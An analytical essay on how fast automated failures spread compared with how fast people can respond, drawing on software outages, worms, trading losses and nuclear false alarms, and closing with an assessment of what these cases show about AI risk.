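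Under that load, servers stopped responding, and the system automatically sent their traffic to the rest. In Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage*, Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna puts the initial shortage at nearly 14% of capacity, enough to give each remaining server about 16% more work. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive, and the same traffic would have given each remaining server at least five times its usual load. The update only introduced the fault, and positive feedback spread the failure, much as it did among Ohio's power lines. A separate problem disabled the barriers between parts of the system. Waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed servers that came back, so the outage lasted almost 24 hours.

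The next afternoon, the FAA stopped departures across the country. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that instability spread to 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic and that flights resumed after nearly five hours. The FAA's older equipment had been receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. According to WSOC-TV's *FAA leader to face Congress*, the trouble sometimes affected both the primary and backup lines.

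L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, said on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible and that a change from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse. KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says* notes that the FAA had not yet confirmed this. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the newly installed device, disputed that it was at fault and told Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, that the device worked "exactly as it was configured". Both companies have an interest in the answer, so the cause is less settled than in Microsoft's case.

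A failure at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November slowed payments for much of a day, including those of other banks' customers dealing with Chase. The bank blamed a software bug. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* cites an FBI official who traced the failure to a software release that morning, but the bank has published much less detail than Microsoft or AWS.

The timing led to speculation about AI. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, citing a technology expert, suggested that AI could be responsible for the outages (Edwards, 2026, *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*). He argued that when AI writes and repairs code, one change can set off others, as in a house renovation. That could happen, but he did not connect it to the software that failed.

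The evidence against AI involvement is strongest for Microsoft, which described the defect in detail and, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*, ruled out the use of AI tools. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* reports that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", but he said so a day after the failure, while investigators were still looking for the cause. JPMorgan's announcement does not explain how its bug arose, so it doesn't show whether AI had any part in writing the code. Officials and company leaders have called the three outages unrelated, and nobody seems to have published evidence of a link.

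### Staged release and its cost

The standard defence against a bad update is staged release. The company sends the update to a small group of machines, often called the canary, watches them for a while, and continues only if they stay healthy. CrowdStrike adopted this method for its Rapid Response Content after July 2024, with a waiting period at each stage.

The table shows an invented schedule for 8.5 million machines, with a two-hour wait between stages.

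| Stage | Share of machines | Machines with the update | Time since first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 8,500 | 0 hours |
| 2 | 1% | 85,000 | 2 hours |
| 3 | 10% | 850,000 | 4 hours |
| 4 | 100% | 8.5 million | 6 hours |

The company can stop the rollout after 8,500 crashes if the update crashes machines immediately, but 90% of customers wait six hours for a sound update.

How well a stage detects a fault depends on how common the fault is. If the fault affects a proportion p of machines and the stage has n machines, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A stage of 1,000 machines is almost certain to reveal a fault that affects one machine in 100. For a fault that affects one in 10,000, the chance is below 10%, and the stage would need about 30,000 machines to reach 95%. Someone also has to notice that the update, rather than some ordinary problem, caused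 the crash. CrowdStrike's July file crashed practically every machine that used it, so testing it on a handful of computers would have revealed the fault.

Staged release is much less effective against dormant faults. The February mismatch still got through CrowdStrike's staged process for new sensor versions because nothing had yet used the 21st input. The July file needed a staged release too, although CrowdStrike classed it as configuration data, not code. Microsoft's July change reached the world over several weeks, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, and its load tests had used less powerful machines that were less prone to the fault. By November the change was too old for Microsoft's usual tools to reverse quickly.

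The FAA's contractor had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without trouble, but that record is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Even if one in 50 installations caused a flood of messages, the chance of 68 in a row without one would be about one in four.

Security companies have the best reason to resist delaying updates, since customers in the last stage of a rollout remain exposed while attackers are active. But a delay of a few hours would have made little difference against Slammer or NotPetya, because fixes for the flaws they used had been available for months. Delay matters more for a newly discovered attack, when the company may have to weigh a known threat against the risk that its own update is faulty.

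CrowdStrike now lets customers choose when they receive such files. A hospital might sensibly wait, but it then relies on other customers to go first. If they all waited, nobody would find a fault before the last stage.

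## Time to damage against human response time

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, which is fast for a company but was too slow to keep 8.5 million computers from crashing. FirstEnergy's operators had about an hour to save their grid but were unaware of the danger for most of that time. Comparing response time with time to damage allows such different failures to be measured on one scale.

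Response time includes detecting a problem, diagnosing it, deciding what to do and acting. At Knight Capital, staff spent most of the 45 minutes on diagnosis, looking for the fault while the program kept trading. A circuit breaker skips diagnosis, and its designers make the decision in advance when they set the limit.

### Steady loss and doubling growth

If damage builds up at a constant rate r, the total after a response time R is

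D = r × R

Knight's average loss was about $10.2 million a minute.

A worm's damage grows differently. If one machine has the worm at the start and the number doubles every d seconds, then after a response time R the number of infected machines is

n = 2^(R/d)

until n reaches the number of vulnerable machines and can grow no further. For Slammer, d was initially about 8.5 seconds and there were at least 75,000 vulnerable machines.

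| Response time | Loss at Knight's average rate | Machines infected at Slammer's initial rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | $5 million | 12 |
| 1 minute | $10 million | 133 |
| 2 minutes | $20 million | 17,800 |
| 4 minutes | $41 million | 75,000 (all) |
| 45 minutes | $460 million | 75,000 (all) |

The last column slightly overstates the speed, because a real worm's growth slows, as Slammer's did.

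Halving the response time always halves the loss at Knight. For the Slammer worm, responding faster makes no difference until the response time falls below about 2.3 minutes, so cutting it from 45 minutes to four would have saved no machines. Below 2.3 minutes, every few seconds matter, and halving the response time reduces the number of infected machines to its square root. Responding in one minute instead of two would have left 133 infected machines instead of 17,800.

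Some failures fit neither formula because they have a deadline. Until 4:05:57 p.m., operators in Ohio could have prevented the blackout by cutting off some customers, but after that they could do nothing useful. Ariane 5 also had a deadline, about two seconds after its first computer shut down.

### The cases compared

The times below are measured from the first wrong action unless the entry gives another starting point. Several are approximate because investigators recorded them for other purposes.

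| Case | Time to serious damage | Time to detection | Time to stop | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Under a second for one overdose in Tyler | Under a month (a physicist's suspicion) | 20 months, until hospitals were advised to end routine use | Diagnosis and decision, about ten months each |
| Morris worm | Under 8 hours (overload in Utah) | Under 11 hours (first posted warning) | Up to six days for most sites | Action: getting repairs to other sites |
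| Ariane 5 | 2 seconds | Too short for people | Never | None could begin |
| Bellingham pipeline | About 90 minutes from rupture to fire | Up to 66 minutes | Too late to prevent the fire | Detection |
| Slammer | 10 minutes | Not recorded | About an hour, for filters at many sites | Not known |
| 2003 blackout | About an hour from the loss of the first major line | About 40 minutes | Never, by operators | Detection |
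| Flash crash | About 13 minutes | Automatic | 13 minutes, by a five-second pause | None for people |
| Knight Capital | Minutes | About 5 minutes at most | 45 minutes | Diagnosis |
| Lion Air 610 | Just over 9 minutes | 11 seconds to the first correction | Never | Diagnosis |
| CrowdStrike | Almost immediate on each machine | Not published | 78 minutes to withdraw the file, ten days to restore about 99% of sensors | Action: repairing machines |

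In five of the ten cases, detection or diagnosis took at least as long as any other step. Stopping the system was often simple: a command at Knight, two switches on the Boeing 737 MAX, or a hospital's decision to take a machine out of service. Action took longest in the Morris worm and CrowdStrike cases, where people had to repair thousands or millions of separate computers. The table contains only failures that became serious, so it can't show how often people respond in time.

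Operators can notice a weakness in a system without noticing the failures that follow. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* records that a FirstEnergy operator was worried about low voltage as early as 1:13 p.m., an hour before the alarms failed, and asked for more voltage support. His concern did not help him notice the lines that failed later.

The flash crash was also hard to detect at first. Drum (2010) wrote that such events were no longer "happening at human speeds", but that is true only of the last few minutes. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, high-frequency traders absorbed the selling for the first nine minutes, sold aggressively for three, and then passed contracts among themselves for a minute and a half until the automatic pause. Once those traders began to sell, someone watching the market would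 have had about four and a half minutes to react before the pause, and would have needed to tell the crash from an ordinary bad afternoon.

Slammer was easy to detect because it generated so much traffic. *Inside the Slammer Worm* points out that a more sophisticated worm could have stopped searching once it had infected every vulnerable machine. If the spread had lasted only ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and investigators might never have found many of the infected machines.

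When diagnosis is slow, people are tempted to act on a guess, and this did harm in several cases. Knight's staff removed the new code from seven healthy servers and so started the old program on those too. In Bellingham, the controllers restarted a pipeline that had already burst. The Tyler operator pressed the key to proceed after an overdose. In all three cases, people changed or restarted a system when stopping it, or leaving it stopped, would have been safer. But the administrators who shut off their mail in 1988 also delayed the instructions for fighting the worm. Stopping a system before diagnosing the fault is therefore good advice only if stopping is safe for everyone who depends on the system.

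### How fast worm defences would have to be

Researchers have calculated the necessary response time most carefully for worms. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated different defences against a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion addresses. Each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second. The study's "reaction time" covered detecting the worm, telling everyone taking part in the defence, and switching on the block.

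The researchers compared two ways of blocking the worm:

- Address blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines known to have the worm.
- Content filtering blocks any message that contains a pattern of data characteristic of the worm.

The study judged each defence by the share of vulnerable machines infected after 24 hours, and counted a defence as completely effective if that share stayed at or below 1%. It used the infection level that 95% of simulated outbreaks stayed below, rather than the average, because a worm that happens to find a few victims early spreads much faster. After four hours without any defence, the worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but the 95% level was 80%.

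If the whole Internet took part, blacklisting had to work within 20 minutes, while content filtering could take up to two hours. About one address in 12,000 was vulnerable, so an infected machine making ten attempts a second found a victim roughly every 20 minutes. If blacklisting takes longer than that to block each infected machine, each one infects more than one other on average, and the worm keeps growing. A filter needs only one update to block every copy of the worm from then on, including copies on machines that nobody has identified.

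Faster worms leave much less time to respond. To limit a worm making 100 attempts a second to 10% of machines, blacklisting had to take effect within three minutes and filtering within 18. At 1,000 attempts a second, even filtering had to take effect within two minutes. Slammer made about 4,000 attempts a second per machine but had about a fifth as many targets as the study's worms, so by the study's scaling rule it was roughly as fast as the 1,000-attempt worm. Administrators took about an hour to install filters against Slammer by hand.

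The researchers then tested filtering by only part of the Internet. They placed about 339,000 machines that Code Red had infected on a map of the Internet's networks from the day of the outbreak, and assumed the two-hour reaction time for content filtering. With filters at the borders of 75% of customer networks, the worm still infected more than 25% of the vulnerable machines. With filters at the 20 largest Internet providers, it reached only a minority, and with filters at the 40 largest, it reached less than 5%. Large providers were more effective because they also carry other networks' traffic. The ten largest covered almost 90% of the paths between vulnerable machines.

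Even the 100 largest internet providers could not keep infection below 18% for a worm making 100 infection attempts a second, however quickly they reacted. The worm spread through the small fraction of paths that their filters missed. Once the providers reacted fast enough, only filtering by more providers would have reduced the spread further.

A real defence would probably have less time than these figures suggest, because the simulated filters never blocked legitimate traffic, every participant learned of the worm at the same moment, and the worm never changed its content to avoid the filter. The researchers did not rely on repairs because, after Code Red, it took 16 days for most machines to get the fix, and thousands still lacked it six weeks later.

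### Half a second

*The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) considers a worm that does not need to search for targets, because its author lists the vulnerable machines beforehand and plans which copy will infect which machines. In the paper's fastest design, one very well-connected computer infects 9,260 machines, and each of these infects 107 more, for a total of about a million.

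The researchers simulated this worm 100 times, using measured Internet delays and the sending speeds of machines infected by an earlier worm. It reached 95% of the machines in 510 milliseconds and 99% in 1.2 seconds. A version that had to open a connection to each machine before infecting it took 1.3 seconds to reach 95%. Some of the same researchers had estimated in 2002 that such a worm would need up to 30 seconds, and they now wrote that they had "grossly over-estimated" the time. The doubling formula does not apply here, because the worm spreads in only two steps and sending messages across the Internet takes up most of the time.

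Nobody had reported such a worm in use, and the half-second figure depends on generous assumptions. The attacker needs an accurate list, and the machines that pass the worm on need fast connections. If a tenth of the listed machines were not vulnerable, the worm would miss about 19% of the list. However, *Top speed of flash worms revisited* (Nicol, 2006) found that sending the copies in a better order would make the worm roughly two to five times faster. The simulation is best read as a worst case for designers of defences, not a forecast.

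In that worst case, detection alone is almost useless. A decoy computer might notice the worm immediately, but it would have less than a second to send the rest of the network a warning that other machines could act on. Staniford and colleagues concluded that defences would probably have to delay suspicious traffic before anyone knew whether it was a worm. They thought the best hope at the time was to prevent attackers from getting the list, which does not depend on response time.

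### The cost of stopping automatically

An automatic stop can act before people have diagnosed a problem and decided what to do, but it can also trigger when nothing is wrong or do damage of its own. Whether it is worth having depends on how often it triggers falsely, how much loss or disruption each stop causes, and how much damage it prevents.

Suppose an automatic limit of $200 million on Knight's positions had wrongly halted trading once a month, at a cost of $100,000 each time. (The frequency and cost are invented.) These false alarms would have cost $1.2 million a year. At Knight's average rate of loss, the limit would have saved about $446 million on 1 August 2012, so it would have paid for itself if it prevented one such loss every 370 years. If each false alarm had cost ten times as much, the limit would have needed to prevent one such loss every 37 years.

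The calculation is harder when stopping a system harms other people. Filtering worked well against Slammer because the worm used a channel that few important services needed. Moore and colleagues warned in their study of Slammer that if the worm had used the channel for ordinary web traffic, blocking that traffic could have done more harm than the worm. Blacklisting has a similar weakness, since a mistaken entry cuts off a healthy machine.

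A stop can also be correct for one part of a system and harmful to the whole, as with the relays in the 2003 blackout, the trading firms' risk limits in the flash crash and AWS's health checks in 2025. Each safeguard acted on information about its own part without accounting for what the others were doing. Adding more safeguards of the same kind would probably have made these failures worse.

Brief, reversible stops are easier to justify. The pause in the E-mini market lasted only five seconds, so an occasional false alarm would have done little harm. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter new orders and so leading to the recovery. It has an interest in saying so, but the SEC's preliminary slides (2010) also date the start of the rebound to the pause. The shutdown of Ariane 5's reference units was irreversible, because they could not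 restart in flight.

Slowing a system down is another option. *Internet Quarantine* describes a proposal by the researcher Matthew Williamson to limit how quickly each computer can contact machines it has not contacted before. If every computer had such a limit, a worm might spread up to ten times more slowly, with little effect on ordinary use. Only the ratio of response time to doubling time matters in the doubling formula, so slowing the worm tenfold has the same effect as responding ten times faster. At a tenth of its speed, Slammer would have doubled every 85 seconds and infected about three machines in two minutes instead of 17,800. It would still have reached all 75,000 in about 23 minutes if nobody had stopped it.

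False alarms also change how people behave. Therac-25 operators got used to clearing the machine's pauses with a single key. An automatic stop this easy to cancel protects people only if its alarms are rare and clear enough that operators take them seriously.

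## What kept the damage limited

Slammer infected nearly every machine it could before anyone filtered its traffic, yet most of them suffered little. In *Sapphire/slammer worm shatters previous Internet speed records*, Graham, Sloman and Yang report that many operators shut down the infected computer, disconnected it, installed the patch and restarted it with few ill effects. Because people responded far too late to stop the worm, something else must have limited the damage.

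The table sorts these limits by origin. A limit came from design if someone added it to prevent harm, from nature if any system of that kind would have it, and from luck if it depended on a mistake or on a choice that could easily have gone the other way.

| Limit | Example | Origin | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion of the medium | Slammer filled the network links it needed | Nature | A worm that sends fewer messages |
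| Self-exposure | Extra copies of the Morris worm slowed computers until people noticed | Luck | A working check for existing copies |
| Narrow range of targets | The Morris worm ran on two makes of computer | Nature, and the author's choice | A flaw in more widely used software |
| Harmless payload | Neither the Morris worm nor Slammer destroyed data | Luck | A few more lines of code |
| Capital or trading partners | Knight Capital had a finite amount to lose | Nature | More capital or credit |
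| Physical end state | Ariane 5 could be lost only once | Nature | Shared designs or links that carry the fault elsewhere |
| One fix for every copy | A single web address stopped WannaCry | Luck, and the sameness of the copies | Copies that differ, or a new version |
| People between warning and action | US and Soviet officers doubted false reports of nuclear attack | Design | Automatic retaliation, or too little time |

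### Limits on the worms

Slammer filled the network links it needed, which limited its own traffic but did little to reduce infections, since it still reached nearly every vulnerable machine. The full links also caused most of the harm. According to *Inside the Slammer Worm*, most disruptions occurred because infected machines saturated their own site's connection or crashed its network equipment. A worm that sent fewer messages would have caused less disruption but could have infected just as many machines.

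The Morris worm gave itself away by overloading computers. With one copy per machine, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Some runaway systems reached only a narrow range of targets, which limited the damage. The Morris worm never spread beyond the Internet, although gateways connected the Internet to other kinds of network. Slammer could infect only machines with a flaw in one Microsoft database product. A narrow range helps less when the target is popular. CrowdStrike's faulty file affected only one company's customers, but those customers had 8.5 million vulnerable machines online.

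The harmless payloads were the least reliable limit on the damage. Nicholas Weaver, a Berkeley researcher, told Graham and colleagues that a slightly larger version of Slammer could have erased the hard drives of infected machines. The MIT and Berkeley teams that took the Morris worm apart in 1988 had a similar worry. They had turned it back into readable code by the morning of 4 November, but according to Eichin and Rochlis, they agreed to keep that code private because they feared somebody would release a damaging variant before other sites had made repairs. NotPetya, which scrambled the data on every machine it reached, gives some idea of the damage a destructive payload would have added.

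### Money and physical end states

Knight's program would have kept sending orders even after the firm could no longer pay for them. Another 45 minutes at the average rate would have taken the loss past $900 million, and Knight needed $400 million of new money to survive losing half that much. A firm's capital limits what its owners can lose, but further losses fall on its lenders and trading partners.

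A runaway trading program also needs someone to trade with, and in the flash crash the shortage of buyers made the damage worse because each sale pushed prices down further. Besides the five-second pause, two things limited the damage. The fund company's program had a fixed total of 75,000 contracts to sell, and low prices eventually attracted buyers.

Physical end states limit damage most dependably, but the end state is often the disaster itself. The crash of flight 610 ended MCAS's effect on that aircraft, but other aircraft kept flying with the same design, and one of them crashed less than five months later. Relays and weak links to other regions determined where the blackout on the north-eastern grid ended. The relays were there by design, although their owners had set them mainly to protect equipment.

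### The WannaCry off switch

Identical copies of a system fail together, but the same repair can also work on all of them. A single filter blocked Slammer's traffic, and deleting one file repaired any computer that CrowdStrike's update had crashed. In May 2017 a security researcher stopped the WannaCry worm by registering a domain name, without knowing that this would stop it.

WannaCry encrypted the files on each Windows computer it infected, demanded a ransom and searched for more computers to infect. It began to spread at about 8 a.m. Universal Time on Friday 12 May and soon reached hospitals across Britain. International Business Times UK reported attacks in over 70 countries.

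The researcher, who writes as MalwareTech, told the story a day later in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). He was on holiday that week and came back from lunch at about 2:30 p.m. British time to find reports of infected hospital systems all over the country. He obtained a copy of the program, ran it on a test machine and saw that it tried to contact an unregistered Internet domain, which he registered at once.

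He had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year because criminals often control infected computers through them, and he was not looking for an off switch in this one. He would direct each domain to a "sinkhole", a server that records which infected machines connect to it and keeps the criminals from controlling them.

When WannaCry started on a computer, it first tried to connect to a particular web domain. It exited if the connection succeeded, and otherwise encrypted the files and spread. When the researcher MalwareTech registered the domain, he therefore stopped new infections everywhere, but for hours nobody on his team knew. An analyst at another company could not understand why the sample MalwareTech had sent him would not run. At about 6:30 p.m. an employee examined the code and wrongly reported that the registration had triggered the encryption, which caused some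 panic. Another researcher, Darien Huss, had just posted that the registration had stopped the malware.

MalwareTech settled the question with a test. He ran the program again and nothing happened. Then he changed a setting on his machine so that the connection to the domain would fail, and this time the program encrypted his files.

Some people thought WannaCry's creators had included the domain check deliberately as an off switch. MalwareTech thinks it was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers often study malicious programs in a sealed environment that answers every request for an Internet address, even for domains that do not exist. A program can test for such an environment by contacting a non-existent domain and quitting if it gets an answer. The malicious program Necurs tries five random domains and quits if they all give the same answer. WannaCry always used the same domain,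 so registering it made every copy behave as if it were under study.

The WannaCry kill switch was a fragile limit on the damage. It did nothing for computers already encrypted, and given how the code worked, it could not protect machines that could not reach the domain. The sinkhole servers came close to their maximum load that afternoon, partly because they were also handling another criminal network that had been taken over the week before. If they had failed, new copies would have started encrypting again.

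MalwareTech warned that the attackers could remove the check. On 15 May, Check Point's *WannaCry* (2017) described a new sample that kept the check but used a different domain, which the company registered.

### False alarms of nuclear attack

Around 1980, computers in the US missile warning system could raise an alarm, but only people could order a response. Satellites detected the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars tracked the missile. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado combined the data and sent warnings to other command posts, including the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. Officers assessed a possible attack in up to three stages of conference, and only the last, a missile attack conference, brought in the president. Nobody had ever convened one, according to the Senate report *Recent False Alerts from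 the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980).

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack used for testing appeared on live displays at NORAD and other command centres. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the event in a memorandum to President Carter, attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Officers noticed inconsistencies within a minute and judged the alarm false in under six. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the satellites and radars had detected nothing. Newspapers blamed someone loading the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that tests had failed to reproduce the exact failure.

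At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles launched from submarines, and the number soon jumped to 200. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The cause was a faulty chip that cost 46 cents, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). To check its lines, NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some zeros to 2s at random. NORAD's own screens stayed clear because they received their data by another route.

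According to Hart and Goldwater, officers doubted the warning within minutes because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts saw different numbers. Yet one aircraft, the Pacific Command's airborne command post, took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because the procedure was already under way. NORAD then added a software check to catch the error. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the check did not immediately identify the false warnings when they returned on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

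The Soviet Union had a similar alarm on 26 September 1983, during a period of high tension with the West. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the early-warning bunker (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000) when its computers reported one American missile and then four more. The sun, the satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. A program meant to filter out such reflections had failed, according to RFE/RL. Petrov judged the alarm false. According to Physics Today, ground radar showed nothing unusual, and he later explained that he distrusted the satellites and that a real attack would have involved a barrage of missiles.

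In all of these alarms, people had a second source of information and some time to consult it. A missile from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, but one from a submarine could take much less. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, nearly ran out of time. By his account, a night-time call told him of 250 missiles, and a second call raised the number to 2,200. He was a minute from telephoning the president when a third call reported that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979 and Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980, which fits the time of night better.

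Less time or more automation would weaken this limit. Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command, thinks US safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when planners adopted the option of launching missiles during an attack. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system that could carry out a semi-automatic strike if, for example, nuclear weapons were exploding and contact with the leadership had been lost. It left the final step to a few officers in a bunker.

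### Outcomes missing from the record

If one of these alarms had led to nuclear war, probably far fewer people, and perhaps none, would be alive to study it. People looking back will therefore tend to find that every alarm ended safely, even if the risk was high.

US officers convened four threat assessment conferences, the second of the three stages, in 1979 and the first half of 1980. If each had the same chance q of ending in war, the chance that all four ended safely is (1 − q)^4, which is 66% if q is 10% and 6% if q is 50%. Four safe endings are good evidence against a 50% risk but weak evidence against a 10% risk, even before considering that a war would have left fewer people to look back. Suppose it would have left a tenth as many. If q were 50%, about 40% of all the people looking back would still find four safe endings. If war left nobody, all of them would, and the safe endings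 would be no evidence about the risk. Philosophers disagree about whether to correct for this selection effect. Some argue that our existence is itself evidence of low risk, because safer histories contain more people, and that this cancels the effect.

Observer selection matters only for outcomes that would eliminate the observers. If the Slammer worm or Knight Capital's trading loss had been ten times worse, just as many people would have been alive to write about it.

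The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarized by the National Security Archive, argues that officers might have reacted more drastically if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. On 15 March 1980, less than three months before the faulty chip caused its alarms, Soviet submarines launched missiles in a training exercise, and one missile seemed to be heading for the United States, which set off a threat assessment conference.

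### Losses with rare extremes

The worst past loss can also be a poor guide to future losses when the record is complete. Suppose nine past failures and all future ones come from the same distribution of losses. The next failure then has a one in ten chance of being the worst so far, and there is an even chance that at least one of the next nine will be worse than any of the first nine.

How much worse it might be depends on the shape of the distribution. Losses with rare extreme values often roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

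P(loss > x) = (m / x)^a

where m is the smallest loss counted and a smaller value of a makes extremes more common. The table compares a Pareto distribution with a = 1 to an exponential distribution, in which very large losses are much rarer. It assumes that a new failure has already broken the record. For the exponential case, the old record is 2.8 times the average loss, which is typical of nine cases.

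| Size of the new record | Pareto, a = 1 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| More than twice the old one | 50% | 6% |
| More than ten times the old one | 10% | Practically zero |

Nine cases are too few to show which distribution the losses follow. Even if it is a Pareto distribution, the usual estimate of its exponent, a, has a margin of error of about two-thirds of the estimate in either direction.

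The Morris worm infected a few thousand computers in 1988, Code Red infected more than 359,000 in 2001, and CrowdStrike's file crashed 8.5 million in 2024. Much of that increase came from growth in the number of connected computers, so it was too optimistic to assume that the distribution of incident sizes stays the same.

Some limits cap losses. The Slammer worm, for example, could infect only machines with the flaw it exploited. A harmless payload is not such a cap, because the next worm's author can choose a harmful one.

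### Repeated recovery as resilience

Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 "the total system worked properly", because people correctly judged the false data and prevented any irrevocable step. Their evidence went beyond a few famous alarms. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147, about two a week, to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only four incidents went on to the second stage and none to the third. If each of the 147 had carried the same risk of war, and that risk had been above about 2%, the chance of no war would have been under 5%, ignoring selection effects. Most were probably never close to war, though, so this is weak evidence about the few serious ones.

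The military also learned from its mistakes. No fighters took off during the false warnings of June 1980. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, describes changes to the messages and a separate site for testing software, but also says that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis".

Recovery is good evidence of resilience when whatever stopped the harm was put there to stop it. This is mostly true of the American alarms, because the warning system had two kinds of sensor so that one could check the other. The 1983 alarm is a weaker case, since the filter failed and much depended on Petrov's judgement. WannaCry is a mixed case, because the off switch was an accident, but MalwareTech found it because he routinely registered such domains and other researchers shared samples with him. The harmless payloads of Slammer and the Morris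 worm are not evidence of resilience.

In November 1979 Brown told Carter that the false alarm was, overall, considerably reassuring. By June 1980, after three more in two weeks, he wrote that they had further weakened his confidence in the computers, and he worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real warning. He still trusted the human safeguards, and in a memo quoted by TIME he assured Carter that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. A few false alarms that ended safely are too little evidence for that claim.

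## What writers on AI risk infer from these cases

Many writers on AI risk argue from events such as false alarms of nuclear attack that AI systems could do great harm even if nobody wants it. By contrast, in 1979 Harold Brown found one such alarm reassuring because officers had caught it.

A precedent can support the claim that something is possible, that it is likely, or that it would be severe. One clear case is enough to show that it is possible, but not that it is likely. Showing that it would be severe requires a case of comparable size, or a reason to expect the next one to be larger. The table sorts the main published arguments by these three claims.

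| Premise | Case offered | What must carry over to AI | What the case supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm needs no malice | Mariner 1, Boeing 737 MAX | Faults or badly set goals that tests miss | Possibility |
| People cannot supervise machines that act much faster than they do | Knight Capital, the flash crash | A time to damage shorter than the response time, with no automatic stop | Possibility, and likelihood wherever both conditions hold |
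| Sound parts can fail together | The flash crash | Systems that react to one another with little slack | Possibility |
| Identical copies fail together | F-22 fighters at the date line | One model, or one flaw, in many places | Possibility, and greater severity than a single failure |
| Slow adoption can end in sudden loss of control | The flash crash | Dependence that people cannot quickly undo | Possibility of a sudden failure, but not of a lasting one |

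### Harm without intent

Few people dispute that automated systems can do serious harm without malice. Writers who stress the point mostly want unintended harm to get as much attention as misuse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, attributes the 1962 loss of the American space probe Mariner 1 to a single missing hyphen in its software. The survey says the probe crashed, but by the usual account a safety officer destroyed it after it veered off course. The case is good evidence that a tiny error can ruin a large project, but it is also an example of a person successfully stopping a system that had gone wrong.

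In *AI Accidents*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Arnold and Toner (2021) expect AI to cause more accidents than space shuttles or nuclear plants did, because it will be used almost everywhere and so there will be more chances for something to go wrong. Their argument is about the number of accidents and doesn't imply that any of them will be large.

Arnold and Toner also list conditions that make accidents more likely or more severe, including competitive pressure, which they illustrate with the 737 MAX. They acknowledge that the aircraft uses no machine learning, but this hardly matters because the comparison depends only on a manufacturer hurrying to match a rival, and AI companies also have rivals.

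### Speed and supervision

Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) makes the most detailed argument about speed. It compares weapons that would choose their own targets with semi-autonomous ones, which wait for a person's approval before each engagement. It defines a system's "damage potential" as the harm it could do after it starts to fail and before a person could correct it. For a weapon, this depends on what it fires and at what, how fast it fires, how much ammunition it carries, its range, and how long the correction takes.

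In an invented example, a weapon carries 40 missiles, fires one every 30 seconds, and starts to choose the wrong targets. If its operator needs ten minutes to notice and intervene, it will fire about 20 missiles, and 100 such weapons in action with the same flaw will fire about 2,000. A weapon that waits for approval might fire one, if the operator then sees the mistake. In Scharre's worst case, a weapon keeps firing until its magazine is empty, so the magazine limits the damage, as a trading firm's capital limits its losses.

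The argument assumes that the person can catch the system's mistakes, and Scharre adds that operators must know enough to do more than approve as a formality. *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) describes a case in which they did not. In 2003, Patriot air-defence systems in Iraq misidentified friendly aircraft, and their operators, nominally in control, trusted the systems and shot the aircraft down. Requiring approval therefore limits the damage from a fast system less than Scharre's comparison suggests, though it still gives the operator a chance to stop after the first mistake.

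According to AI and Faith's review of his book *Army of None*, Scharre also compares autonomous weapons to high-frequency trading because both involve fast, adversarial interactions in settings that nobody controls. The comparison fits the flash crash better than Knight Capital, whose program would have lost money even if no rival had reacted to it. In Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre wrote that regulators can halt trading in a share whose price moves too fast, but nobody can do the same on a battlefield. He fears a "flash war", in which opposing systems escalate a conflict before people can intervene.

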